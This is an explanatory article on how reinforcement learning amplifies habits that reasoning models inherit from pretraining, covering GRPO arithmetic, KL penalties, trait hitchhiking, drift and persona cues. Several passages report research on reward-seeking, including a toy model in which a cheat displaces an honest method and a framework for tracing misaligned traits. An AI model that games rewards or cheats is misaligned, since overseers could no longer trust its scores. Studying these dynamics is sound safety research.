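# How far pretraining explains the behaviours that reinforcement learning amplifies in reasoning models

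## What is a base model, and what does reinforcement learning add to it?

A large language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Developers build one in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to imitate a vast body of text. Further training then turns it into an assistant, or into a reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before it answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) is part of this further training. The model makes its own attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable.

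Reasoning models have recognisable habits. Many open their responses with the same few words, write "wait" and recheck a line of algebra, or repeat certain phrases. Researchers disagree about where these habits come from. Reinforcement learning may have created them, or the model may have learned them earlier from its training text and reinforcement learning may only have made them common. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing what each stage of training does, which we can illustrate with one problem: what is the sum of the prime numbers less than 20? The answer is 77.

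### Tokens, pretraining and mid-training

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. Its vocabulary of tokens is fixed, with 250,624 in the larger models described in *K2-Horizon* (Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, 2026). Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After "2 + 3 =", "5" should get almost all of the probability, while after "The answer is" the probability may be spread over many numbers. Software generates text by sampling, which means drawing one token at random according to these probabilities, appending it, and running the model again on the longer text. (Greedy decoding instead always takes the most probable token.) Because sampling is random, the same prompt can produce different responses. For example, a model asked to add the primes below 20 will probably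 answer 78 if it begins its list with 1, but on the next attempt it may begin with 2 and answer 77.

Pretraining sets these probabilities. The training software takes a passage of real text, compares the model's prediction at each position with the token that comes next, and adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers inside it) to make that token slightly more probable. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. This procedure favours correct answers only to the extent that the text contains them.

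A base model is the model that this kind of training produces, and it continues a question as it would continue any other document. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, executive orders and the calendar of the year 2009. Given the question about primes, a base model might write 77, but it might also write four multiple-choice options, the next question on the worksheet, or a forum reply that refuses to help.

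A few words can shift this mixture a lot. A cue is a short piece of text, often the first words of a response, that changes the kind of text the model writes next. Researchers study cues by prefilling, which means they supply the first tokens of the response, such as "Let's list the primes:", and let the model continue with its weights unchanged. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses prefilling to test whether a fixed opening of one or two tokens can bring out reasoning across many problems.

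Many developers add a stage called mid-training before they consider the base model finished. *OctoThinker* (2025) places mid-training between pretraining and post-training in both compute and data, and traces the term to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition. The objective is usually still next-token prediction, but the data change. Mid-training for the largest K2-Horizon model used about 1.9 trillion further tokens, weighted towards long documents, reasoning, code, instruction following and records of software agents at work. Data at this stage might include thousands of worked arithmetic problems, some of which test each number below 20 for divisors.

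A habit that "comes from the base model" can be present before any reinforcement learning on that model and still originate in the reinforcement learning of another model, whose output was in the training data. Base models in 2026 are trained on far more than web pages written by humans. About 10 trillion of K2-Horizon's pretraining tokens are synthetic, which means that AI systems helped to produce them. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a small reasoning model trained on reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards its answer, in every phase of pretraining and mid-training. These traces made up most of the data in the mid-training phases.

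### Fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning

Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model. Its simpler part is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People or other models write good responses to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them, with the same next-token objective as before. For the sum of the primes, an example might contain the question, a list of the eight primes, a running total and the words "The answer is 77". The training raises the probability of those tokens.

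In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model samples its own responses instead of being given them. A program extracts the final answer from each response and compares it with the known answer. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. Lambert illustrates this check with a sum of primes whose correct answer is 77. A response that lists the primes carefully and reaches 77 gets a reward of 1, but so does one that leaves out 2, makes a slip in the addition, and reaches 77 by luck.

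Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a widely used way to train a model on these scores. The model first samples a group of responses to one question; *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used 16 per question. Suppose 4 of the 16 reach 77. The group's average score is then 0.25, so each correct response is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation of the scores, here about 0.43, which gives each correct response a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

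Every token in a response then receives that response's value. Training pushes up the probability of each token in the four correct responses, given the text before it, and pushes down the probability of each token in the twelve wrong ones. It does not identify which tokens contributed to the score. An opening "Okay, so" gets the same value as the step that brought the total to 77, so a phrase can become more common even though nobody rewards it specifically. If all 16 responses are right, or all 16 are wrong, every difference from the average is zero and the scores don't push the probabilities in either direction.

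Many runs also penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, such as the base model it started from. The penalty can be proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Suppose the base model opens its response with "The" half the time and with "First" the other half, and the trained model uses them 10% and 90% of the time. The KL divergence of the trained model from the base model at that position is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the probabilities had not changed, it would be 0. The penalty can be weak. DeepSeek multiplied it by 0.001 and replaced the reference model every 400 steps with the latest version of the model in training. Over a run of 10,400 steps, that does little to keep a model near its starting point.

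The order of the stages varies. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the developers trained five specialist versions by reinforcement learning, merged their weights, and then fine-tuned the result on examples. The shortest route, zero-RL, applies reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on examples. The standard example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from its base model DeepSeek-V3-Base. Zero-RL is useful for studying where a model's habits come from, because it removes one possible source, the imitation of chosen responses.

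### What a model can do and what it is likely to do

Two scores recur in this debate. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves with a single sampled response, and pass@k is the share that it solves with at least one of k responses. A model that will probably fail a problem on any one attempt can still be very likely to solve it within several. For example, if it solves the problem in a quarter of its attempts, its pass@1 on that problem is 0.25 and its pass@16 is 1 − 0.75<sup>16</sup>, or about 0.99.

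Reinforcement learning can close that gap without teaching the model any arithmetic. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) isolated 29 school-level word problems that the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong under greedy decoding and got right after reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, the base model had already solved all 29 at least once when sampled 64 times on each problem. Its pass@k rose from 0.235 at k = 1 to 1.00 at k = 64.

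Results at high values of k, however, are hard to interpret. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, points out that when the set of possible answers is small, enough samples will eventually include a correct answer by accident. A program guessing at random among the whole numbers from 1 to 100 would hit 77 at least once in 64 tries about 47% of the time. Failure is just as hard to interpret, because no finite number of samples can distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. Qu therefore asks whether correct solutions are frequent enough for training to find them. A solution that turns up once in five attempts will appear in about 97% of groups of 16, while one that turns up once in 100,000 attempts will appear in roughly one group in 6,000. The base model can produce a correct solution in both cases, but in the second GRPO rarely has one to reinforce.

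Neither score shows which training stage taught the model the solution. A base model's pass@k shows that the model could already produce a solution before reinforcement learning. It could have learned that solution from a web page, a textbook or a synthetic trace from mid-training.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the word "emerged"

The present argument goes back to January 2025, when DeepSeek published its report on R1-Zero. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the response kept its reasoning and its answer between the required markers. A fixed template before every question described an assistant that thinks before it answers. During training, responses grew steadily longer, and pass@1 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The first version of the report gave the final figure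 as 71.0%, which early commentary repeated.

The style of the reasoning caught readers' attention. Partway through an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version of the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and started again. The supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), reports that a set of reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on and spiked after step 8,000. The original abstract of *DeepSeek-R1* said that the model "naturally emerges with" powerful reasoning behaviours. Others took up the idea, including *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), a commentary from the following month that described reflection as arising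 spontaneously.

Saying that reflection "emerged" can mean that nobody rewarded it directly, which is true of R1-Zero. It can also mean that reflection was absent before reinforcement learning. A rising curve is not evidence of that, because a habit that grows from rare to common produces the same curve as one that starts from nothing. DeepSeek's account is consistent with the first, weaker meaning. DeepSeek states in its supplement that the pretraining data for DeepSeek-V3-Base contained a large amount of mathematics and code, so the base model had already been exposed to a significant volume of reasoning traces. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. According to DeepSeek, this exposure lets the base model generate plausible candidate solutions, and reinforcement learning can then identify and improve the good ones. Finding out where the word "wait" itself came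 from requires evidence from outside the R1-Zero run.

### Three claims of different strength

People who say that reinforcement learning "only brings out what was already there" may be making any of three claims:

1. The starting-point claim: reinforcement learning starts from what the base model does.
2. The frequency claim: reinforcement learning mostly changes how often existing behaviours occur.
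3. The ceiling claim: reinforcement learning adds nothing that the base model could not already do.

It is hardly in dispute that zero-RL starts from the base model's behaviour. GRPO scores responses sampled from the model itself, so at the first step it has only the base model's behaviour to work on. Much new behaviour could still emerge later, because each update slightly changes the model that samples the next group of responses, and ten thousand such steps could in principle produce behaviour far from the base model's.

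Testing the frequency claim requires measuring a behaviour's base rate, which is how often the base model shows it before reinforcement learning. Amplification is a rise from a base rate above zero. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical data, in which each set of worked solutions had a recognisable format, and then applied reinforcement learning. The models converged on a single format. In one typical run, pass@1 rose sharply while pass@64 fell a little towards the end. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning changed frequencies, but it does not settle the ceiling claim, because a training run can consist mostly of amplification and still add something new.

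The ceiling claim is by far the hardest to support because it allows no exceptions. Its main evidence is that base models catch up with their RL-trained versions in pass@k when k is large. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reviews this finding but describes the question as still debated. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), however, applied reinforcement learning directly to checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from the middle of pretraining, and both pass@1 and pass@32 went up. A defender of the ceiling claim can reply that the checkpoints might have reached the same solutions in 10,000 samples. That reply is hard to refute, but it stretches "could already do" to cover things that no one would ever see the model do. Even a clear exception to the ceiling claim would not refute the frequency claim, which allows for some exceptions.

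There may be no general answer to whether the base model sets a ceiling on what reinforcement learning can achieve. In their survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Hu, Gu and colleagues compare the pass@k results with reports of solutions that the base model never produced. They suggest that reinforcement learning extends a model's reach when earlier training has supplied the component skills. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that, in a small artificial setting, the outcome depends on how many groups of attempts are likely to contain a success that uses the new behaviour. The amount of training may matter as well. By Lambert's figures, DeepSeek used about 147,000 processor-hours on reinforcement learning for R1, against 2.8 million on pretraining its base model. Lambert has long argued that post-training mainly draws out what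 a base model already contains, but as developers put a growing share of their computing into reinforcement learning, he now expects that view to hold only when post-training uses relatively little computing.

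## How can reinforcement learning spread a phrase that no one rewards?

While DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, words such as "wait" and "check" became several times as frequent, although the reward depended only on the final answer and the format. An example with a single choice shows how this can happen. Suppose a language model opens its response to a particular arithmetic problem with "Let's check each number" with probability p. Responses that open with this phrase are correct with probability a<sub>1</sub>, and the others are correct with probability a<sub>0</sub>. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, regardless of the opening.

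### The push on a phrase that goes with correct answers

The average reward is J = p·a<sub>1</sub> + (1 − p)·a<sub>0</sub>. Training cannot adjust p directly, because the network does not store it. The network computes a score for each option, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. With two options, only the difference between the scores matters, and that difference is the log-odds of the phrase, θ = ln(p/(1 − p)). Raising θ by a small amount raises p by p(1 − p) times that amount, and each unit of p is worth a<sub>1</sub> − a<sub>0</sub> in average reward. So the slope of the reward with respect to the log-odds is

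dJ/dθ = p(1 − p)(a<sub>1</sub> − a<sub>0</sub>).

Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO change θ in proportion to this slope. The phrase therefore becomes more common if responses containing it earn more reward on average than those without it, and less common if they earn less. The speed of the change depends on the factor p(1 − p), which is largest when the model uses the phrase in half its responses. The factor is close to zero when the phrase is very rare or nearly universal, because training then has few responses of one kind to compare with the other.

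If p = 0.10, a<sub>1</sub> = 0.8 and a<sub>0</sub> = 0.4, the slope is 0.09 × 0.4 = 0.036. With the same a<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>0</sub>, the slope would be 0.10 if the phrase started at 50%, and about 0.004 if it started at 1%.

A simpler method shows how the phrase spreads. The developers sample many responses, discard the wrong ones and retrain the model to imitate the rest. If 10 of every 100 responses use the phrase and 8 of those are correct, while 36 of the other 90 are correct, then the phrase appears in 8 of the 44 responses kept, or 18%. Filtering has multiplied the phrase's odds by a<sub>1</sub>/a<sub>0</sub>, which here is 80%/40%, or 2. If the two accuracies stay fixed, the odds double every round, and the phrase goes from 10% of responses to 18%, 31%, 47% and 64%. Over those four rounds, the model's overall accuracy rises from 44% to about 66% only because it uses the phrase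 more often.

If its odds double each round, a phrase that starts at one in a million needs about 20 rounds to reach even odds, because 2<sup>20</sup> is slightly more than a million. Doubling can't raise a phrase that starts at zero, but softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so in practice "zero" means too rare to turn up in the samples.

Policy-gradient training spreads rare phrases far more slowly than those 20 rounds suggest. Under filtering, the time to reach even odds grows with the logarithm of 1/p, so starting from one in a million takes about six times as long as starting from 10%. Under the slope above, the time grows roughly in proportion to 1/p, and the same comparison gives a factor of about 75,000. Sampling makes this worse, because at one in a million, only about one in 62,500 groups of 16 responses would contain the phrase. In the artificial setting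 of *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, there was a threshold in the number of groups likely to contain a success with the new action. Near that threshold the outcome depended on luck, so a single training run could mislead in either direction.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, a preprint from August 2026, tests this dependence on starting probability by rewarding a model for producing one particular string and varying how likely it is to do so before reinforcement learning begins. The experimenters leave one version of the model unchanged, fine-tune a second on the target behaviour to raise its probability, and fine-tune a third on the opposite objective. To keep the model from forgetting everything else, they mix the target quotation, which makes up 20% of the samples, with random lines of film dialogue. The models include OLMo 3 and several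 from the Qwen family. Because the reward is for the string itself, the experiment separates the effect of starting probability from any tendency of the string to appear with correct answers. When the starting rate p is 20%, the factor p(1 − p) is 0.16; when p is one in 10,000, the factor is about 1,600 times smaller.

### Following unrewarded traits through training

The general form of this rule in evolutionary biology is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. It gives the change in a population's average trait from one generation to the next. Its main term is the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, which is positive when the two tend to be high together. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the same equation for language models. The population is the set of possible responses, and reproductive success is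 ω, the factor by which an update multiplies a response's probability. For a trait that can be read off the text, the change in its average equals its covariance with ω.

In the example above, filtering multiplies the probability of every correct response by ω = 1/0.44, or 2.27, and that of every wrong response by ω = 0. The trait is 1 if a response contains the phrase and 0 if it doesn't. The average of ω times the trait is 0.08 × 2.27 = 0.182, and the product of their averages is 1 × 0.10 = 0.10. The difference is 0.082, which matches the phrase's rise from 10% to 18%.

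Soubki and colleagues use the term "hitchhiker" for a trait that becomes more or less common in this way without being a target of the reward. They first simulated 512 prompts with 16 possible responses each. A hidden quality determined how often each response earned a reward, and they attached an irrelevant trait to responses so that it was either more or less common among the good ones. The trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. When no response had the trait, its frequency could not change.

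They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic questions with four answer options. Each prompt included a suggestion from "another person", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. A suggestion that was right 25% of the time was therefore no better than a guess. After 100 updates, models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. Models trained with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no suggestions, showed almost no such effect. The reward rule was the same in every condition, and only the correlation between following the suggestion and being right differed.

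The covariance estimates closely matched the measured changes, which shows that the sampling was accurate but not that anyone could have forecast the result. The Price equation is an identity, true of any reweighting of responses, and computing ω requires the model from after the update. In a second experiment, which comes closer to a forecast, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 features inside Qwen3.5-2B-Base while it trained on school-level word problems. The features were patterns of internal activity identified by a separate program, and the researchers chose them by their correlation with reward before training. Features correlated with correct answers generally became more active, those correlated with wrong answers generally became less active, and uncorrelated features changed little. Most of the change happened within three to five updates, while accuracy kept improving. A correlation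 in the base model can thus predict the direction of a trait's change, but not its size.

### What limits the spread

The rise from 10% to 64% assumed that a<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>0</sub> never change. Real training also improves what the model writes after the opening, which can remove the phrase's advantage. This effect is clearest in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because the best possible outcome then has an exact formula.

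Let π<sub>0</sub>(y) be the probability that the base model gives to a complete response y, and let r(y) be its reward. Training looks for the distribution π that maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence of π from π<sub>0</sub>, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

π*(y) = π<sub>0</sub>(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rewrite the objective using π*. It becomes β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so nothing beats π = π*.

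At this optimum, each correct response has its base probability multiplied by w = exp(1/β), each wrong one keeps its base probability, and dividing by Z rescales them all. Adding up the responses with and without the phrase shows that the odds of the phrase rise by a factor of

(1 + a<sub>1</sub>(w − 1)) / (1 + a<sub>0</sub>(w − 1)),

where a<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>0</sub> are the base model's accuracies. With β = 1, the factor in the example is 1.41, which takes the phrase from 10% to 13.5%. As the penalty weakens, the factor approaches a<sub>1</sub>/a<sub>0</sub> = 2 and never exceeds it. So on this problem the phrase can go from 10% to at most 18%, the level that filtering reached after a single round.

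It stops there because, at the optimum, correct continuations also become more likely after every other opening. When the penalty is weak, nearly all responses at the optimum are correct with or without the phrase, so there is no further reason to prefer it. Reaching 64% requires a model that learns to change its opening but doesn't learn the better continuations. This may well be common in practice, because one opening can serve thousands of problems, while the right continuation differs between problems and may need many examples to learn.

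The limit also allows large increases on hard problems. If the base model solves a problem 40% of the time with the phrase and 2% of the time without it, the odds of the phrase appearing can rise twentyfold, taking its frequency from 10% to 69%. The limit is relative to the reference model, so each time DeepSeek replaced R1-Zero's reference model, a phrase could become more common as long as it was still associated with higher accuracy.

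How far a phrase spreads therefore depends on which parts of a response improve fastest. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for RLVR in which a response's probability changes in proportion to that probability times a measure of its success, plus noise. Biologists call the noiseless version replicator dynamics. The measure of success includes a term for the effect that training on one response has on another. These effects occur in a real network because all its responses depend on the same weights, so a phrase can become more common through training on responses that do not contain it. Even a phrase that never appears in the samples could become more common this way, which could not happen in a model with a separate score for each response.

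*Physics of RL*, an essay with a mathematical toy model, also lets the accuracies change. It is about reward-seeking, meaning reasoning about how to get a high score rather than just doing things that score well. In the toy model, each way of working has its own skill level, which rises faster the more often the model works that way. A way of working that starts with no advantage can still win if its skill improves quickly enough. Skills and habits can also carry over between training tasks. Every task somewhat strengthens a habit that works everywhere, while a trick that suits one task is strengthened mainly by that task and similar ones. The essay concludes that more varied training should favour reward-seeking, as long as reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the narrower skills do.

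A phrase like "let me check that" can also be used on almost any problem, so by the same reasoning varied training should favour it over a remark that suits only geometry. But this conclusion depends on assumptions that the essay calls unrealistic, including that getting better at a task by one route does not help with the other. One reader also wanted the model to include how much training each skill takes to acquire, because reward-seeking may not be worth learning if it merely relies on the local skill for each task. The same reader pointed out that arithmetic carries over well between tasks too, so wide usefulness does not by itself identify reward-seeking.

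Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to replace such qualitative arguments with measurements. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. The stated purpose is to find out which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can act on the cause. Separating the pressures is useful here because a phrase's rising frequency is not enough to determine whether the phrase helped, accompanied something that helped, or spread by chance.

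### How a useless phrase can spread

Suppose now that the phrase makes no difference, so that a<sub>1</sub> = a<sub>0</sub>. Shared credit alone then doesn't make the phrase more likely on average, because every token shares the credit in a correct response and the blame in a wrong one. In the GRPO example with 4 correct responses out of 16, each correct response had a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If the phrase opens all 16 responses, their values add up to zero. They also add up to zero if it opens four responses and one of those is correct.

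In any single group of responses, however, chance can make training push a useless phrase up or down. If the phrase opens 4 of the 16 responses and 4 responses are correct, there is a 24% chance that two or more of the correct ones happen to contain it, in which case training pushes it up, and a 27% chance that none do, in which case training pushes it down. These accidents tend to cancel over many groups, but early ones can matter because a phrase that has become more common by luck appears more often in later groups. When rewards carry no information, the outcome can also depend on the checkpoint being trained. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that identical responses with identical random rewards had different effects on two checkpoints of OLMo-2.

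A useless phrase can also become more common because it tends to appear alongside something useful. Suppose a model tends to write "All done!" after a running total and rarely after a guess. Running totals lead to correct answers, so training makes them more common, and "All done!" becomes more common with them. The phrase contributes nothing to the answer, and its probability after any given running total need not change. It would still look useful if we compared the accuracy of all responses with and without it.

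#### Drift between equally good styles

Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the result, simulated a different effect. In its toy model, two actions earn the same reward and a third earns less. Whichever of the two better-rewarded actions starts out more probable comes to dominate the other, even when the simulation uses exact averages instead of random samples.

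Suppose a model answers with a numbered list 30% of the time, running prose 20%, and a blind guess 50%. Lists and prose are always correct and guesses are always wrong, so the average reward is 0.5, and lists and prose are each 0.5 better than average. With a softmax over three scores, the exact policy gradient on each score is that option's probability times its advantage over the average, which is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for lists and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for prose. Both gain on guessing, but lists gain faster because the model samples them more often. By the time guesses have fallen to 1%, lists are at about 82% and prose at about 17%. The ratio of lists to prose has risen from 1.5 to nearly 5, though the two styles are equally good. Geodesic includes a proof that this ratio keeps rising as long as some worse option remains.

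Filtering out the same model's guesses and retraining it would instead keep the original ratio of 60% lists to 40% prose, as would the KL-regularised optimum. The drift therefore comes from how policy-gradient updates act on softmax scores, not from a preference in the reward. A strong KL penalty should limit the drift. Geodesic notes that its exact results depend on the softmax form and that toy models do not prove what happens in large language models.

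With limited samples, the starting point predicts the outcome less reliably. Geodesic ran twenty simulations from a point where the two good actions were equally likely, and the runs ended in different places depending on what the model happened to sample early. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced the differences between runs. So two developers could train the same base model on the same tasks and get different verbal habits, both of which the base model already had.

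Unequal rewards eventually outweigh differences in how common behaviours were at the start, at least in this toy model. In another simulation, an honest method succeeded 80% of the time and a cheat always succeeded. When cheating was rare enough at the start, the model learned the honest method first, but switched to the cheat after enough further training. A base rate can therefore determine what a model learns in a run of ordinary length, even when it does not determine what the model would eventually learn.

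Drift can also act on differences that don't affect behaviour in training. Geodesic simulated two motives that produced the same behaviour on the training tasks but different behaviour elsewhere. Runs that started with different mixtures of the motives had identical success curves, but only the run that started with more of the good motive behaved well on new tasks.

#### Habits that outlast their use

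A phrase may help early in training and then stop helping. In the running example, the phrase reached 64% because responses with it were twice as likely to be correct. Suppose the model later learns to be right 95% of the time after any opening. Then a<sub>1</sub> − a<sub>0</sub> is zero, so the slope is zero and the phrase stays at 64% instead of falling back to 10%.

Some researchers use the name vestigial reasoning for parts of a reasoning trace that survive in this way, after organs that no longer serve a purpose. For example, a model might be trained to approve or refuse loan applications under a hidden rule that favours Canadians. Early on, traces that mention the applicant's nationality tend to end in the right decision, so training reinforces them. The model may later learn to pick up the nationality directly from the application when it writes its decision. Discussing it beforehand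 then no longer helps, but doesn't lower the score either. One way to test whether the model still needs the discussion is to make it answer without reasoning. When this was done in an informal experiment with a similar loan task, most of the decisions stayed the same.

Critics doubt that much of this survives in practice, because many developers penalise long responses, so useless text lowers the reward. They also suspect that some of the apparent examples come from testing a model on unfamiliar problems, or from training that scored the reasoning as well as the answer. People who defend the idea agree that a length penalty would probably remove much of the useless text, but it could do so slowly. If the phrase makes no difference to accuracy but lowers the reward by 0.01, the slope at 64% is 0.64 × 0.36 × (−0.01), or about −0.002. That is about sixteen times weaker than the push that first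 spread the phrase from 10%, so training could easily end before the habit faded. The objection about length penalties has less force for R1-Zero, because DeepSeek's reward for that model had no length term.

### Five tests of an inheritance explanation

The mechanism suggests five ways to check a claim that a reasoning model inherited a habit from its base model and that reinforcement learning only made it common. The first three concern amplification, and even if a habit passes all of them, we may not know where it came from in the training data.

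1. The behaviour has a base rate. The base model should show it on the same prompts before reinforcement learning, often enough for training to sample it. Failing to see it in 1,000 responses is weak evidence of absence, since a habit with a true rate of 0.3% would escape notice about 5% of the time.

2. The behaviour goes with reward. Responses that contain it should be correct more often than other responses to the same problem. Pooling different problems can mislead, because a phrase that the model uses mainly on easy problems will appear to help. If the behaviour makes no difference, the explanation has to rely on luck, drift or the company that the behaviour keeps, and should provide evidence for whichever it chooses.

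3. Forcing the behaviour reproduces the gain. If the phrase itself matters, prefilling it in the base model should raise accuracy, in the running example from 44% to 80%. If accuracy stays the same, the phrase was probably a by-product of some other change. Prefilling can also fail for a duller reason, which is that the base model rarely sees the phrase in that position.

4. Editing the training data moves the behaviour. Removing the relevant text from pretraining or mid-training, or adding more of it, should change the base rate and then the rate after reinforcement learning. This test can trace a habit to its source, and it is expensive because it requires training the base model again, at least in part.

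5. Reinforcement learning from a base model without the behaviour does not produce it. The comparison needs a second run, with the same rewards and the same amount of training, from a base model that does have the behaviour. It also needs a measurement of how much of the behaviour remained after the experimenters tried to remove it. If the habit appears anyway from a rate too low to detect, the experimenters will not be able to tell whether reinforcement learning created it or found the little that was left.

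## How does a phrase in training text come to signal a good answer?

A model's training text comes from many kinds of author. After the same arithmetic question, one web page may give only the answer, another a student's wrong guess, and a third half a page of careful working. To predict the next token well on all three, a model has to infer which kind of page it is reading. Some words are good evidence of this even when they are unrelated to the problem. After such a word, the model tends to continue with the care and accuracy of the pages where that word usually appears.

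### The arithmetic of a mixture

Suppose that every document belongs to some kind k, such as "worksheet key" or "careful solution". The best prediction of a continuation y after the text x is then an average over the kinds:

P(y | x) = Σ<sub>k</sub> P(k | x) · P(y | x, k).

Here P(k | x) is the probability that the document is of kind k, given the text so far, and P(y | x, k) is how often documents of that kind continue x with y. A cue changes P(k | x). By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds that the document is of kind k by how often the cue appears at that point in documents of that kind, divided by how often it appears there in all other documents.

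Suppose that 10% of the documents containing the question about primes below 20 are careful solutions. These reach the correct answer, 77, 80% of the time, and the other documents reach it 40% of the time. A model that imitates the whole mixture will be right 44% of the time. Suppose also that "Okay, so" opens 45% of the careful solutions and 1% of the other documents. After those words, the odds of a careful solution rise from 1:9 to 5:1, a probability of 83%, and the model's accuracy rises to 73%.

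Only the ratio of the two frequencies matters. A phrase that opens 0.45% of careful solutions and 0.01% of other documents would be just as good a cue, although the model would rarely produce it unprompted. The phrase's literal meaning doesn't affect the calculation. Next-token training pushes a real network's predictions towards the same result, although the network doesn't store a list of kinds of document or work through this sum.

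### Labels and authors

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) supplied this kind of evidence deliberately. They trained a language model on 140 gigabytes of text and began every training sequence with a label for its source, such as Wikipedia, Horror or Reviews. The model then continued the same words differently under each label. Given "A knife", it wrote about a scream and a weeping spider under Horror, and about a satisfied customer, with a rating of 4.0, under Reviews. For some web text, the researchers also included the page's address, and they could then steer the model with invented addresses.

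Ordinary text mostly lacks such labels, so a model has to infer the kind of author from the writing. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that this is how models learn to distinguish true statements from common falsehoods. Authors who are usually right may share other features, such as a formal style, and a model can group them into what the paper calls a persona. If so, training a model to be truthful about one topic should make it more truthful about others.

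Alpaca, a model already fine-tuned to follow instructions, gave truthful answers to 39% of a set of test questions that invite popular misconceptions. This share rose to 74% after fine-tuning on truthful answers to unrelated questions, and fell to 10% after fine-tuning on false answers. Fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary trivia didn't help. But many of the test questions contain a false assumption, so the model may have learned partly that "no" is a good answer. On a second set of questions, truthfulness rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

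A smaller experiment tested the role of the training data directly. Joshi and colleagues invented arithmetic symbols, each with a true and a false reading. For example, a symbol between 3 and 2 might give 5 if its true reading is addition, or 1 if its false reading is subtraction. They trained a small model from scratch on equations from several labelled authors, some of whom mostly used the true readings and others the false ones. For a further set of authors, the training data left out one symbol. When one of these authors had been truthful about the other symbols, the model still gave the true reading of the missing one.

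This generalisation depended on a group of reliable authors. When each of the original authors was right about a different pair of symbols, the model gave the false reading for the most truthful new author, because the most similar author in the training data had that symbol wrong. Joshi and colleagues also found that the model's internal activity encoded both the true and the false result just before it answered, whichever author's label came first. The label thus seems to have selected between answers the model could already compute. But every equation carried its author's label, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could identify the author from style alone.

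### Phrases that change accuracy

An ordinary phrase can have a large effect on a model's accuracy. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) put "Let's think step by step" at the start of the answer and let the model continue. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set of school-level word problems. The phrase did not improve accuracy on commonsense questions.

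The model in these tests, text-davinci-002, had been trained to follow instructions, so it may have followed the phrase as an instruction. But someone might also begin a worked solution with the phrase, and a model that only imitates text would continue with the working. Kojima and colleagues found gains of similar size with PaLM, a Google model without instruction training, which fits the imitation explanation. Their experiment could not separate the two explanations, because the phrase describes careful work and also tends to come before it.

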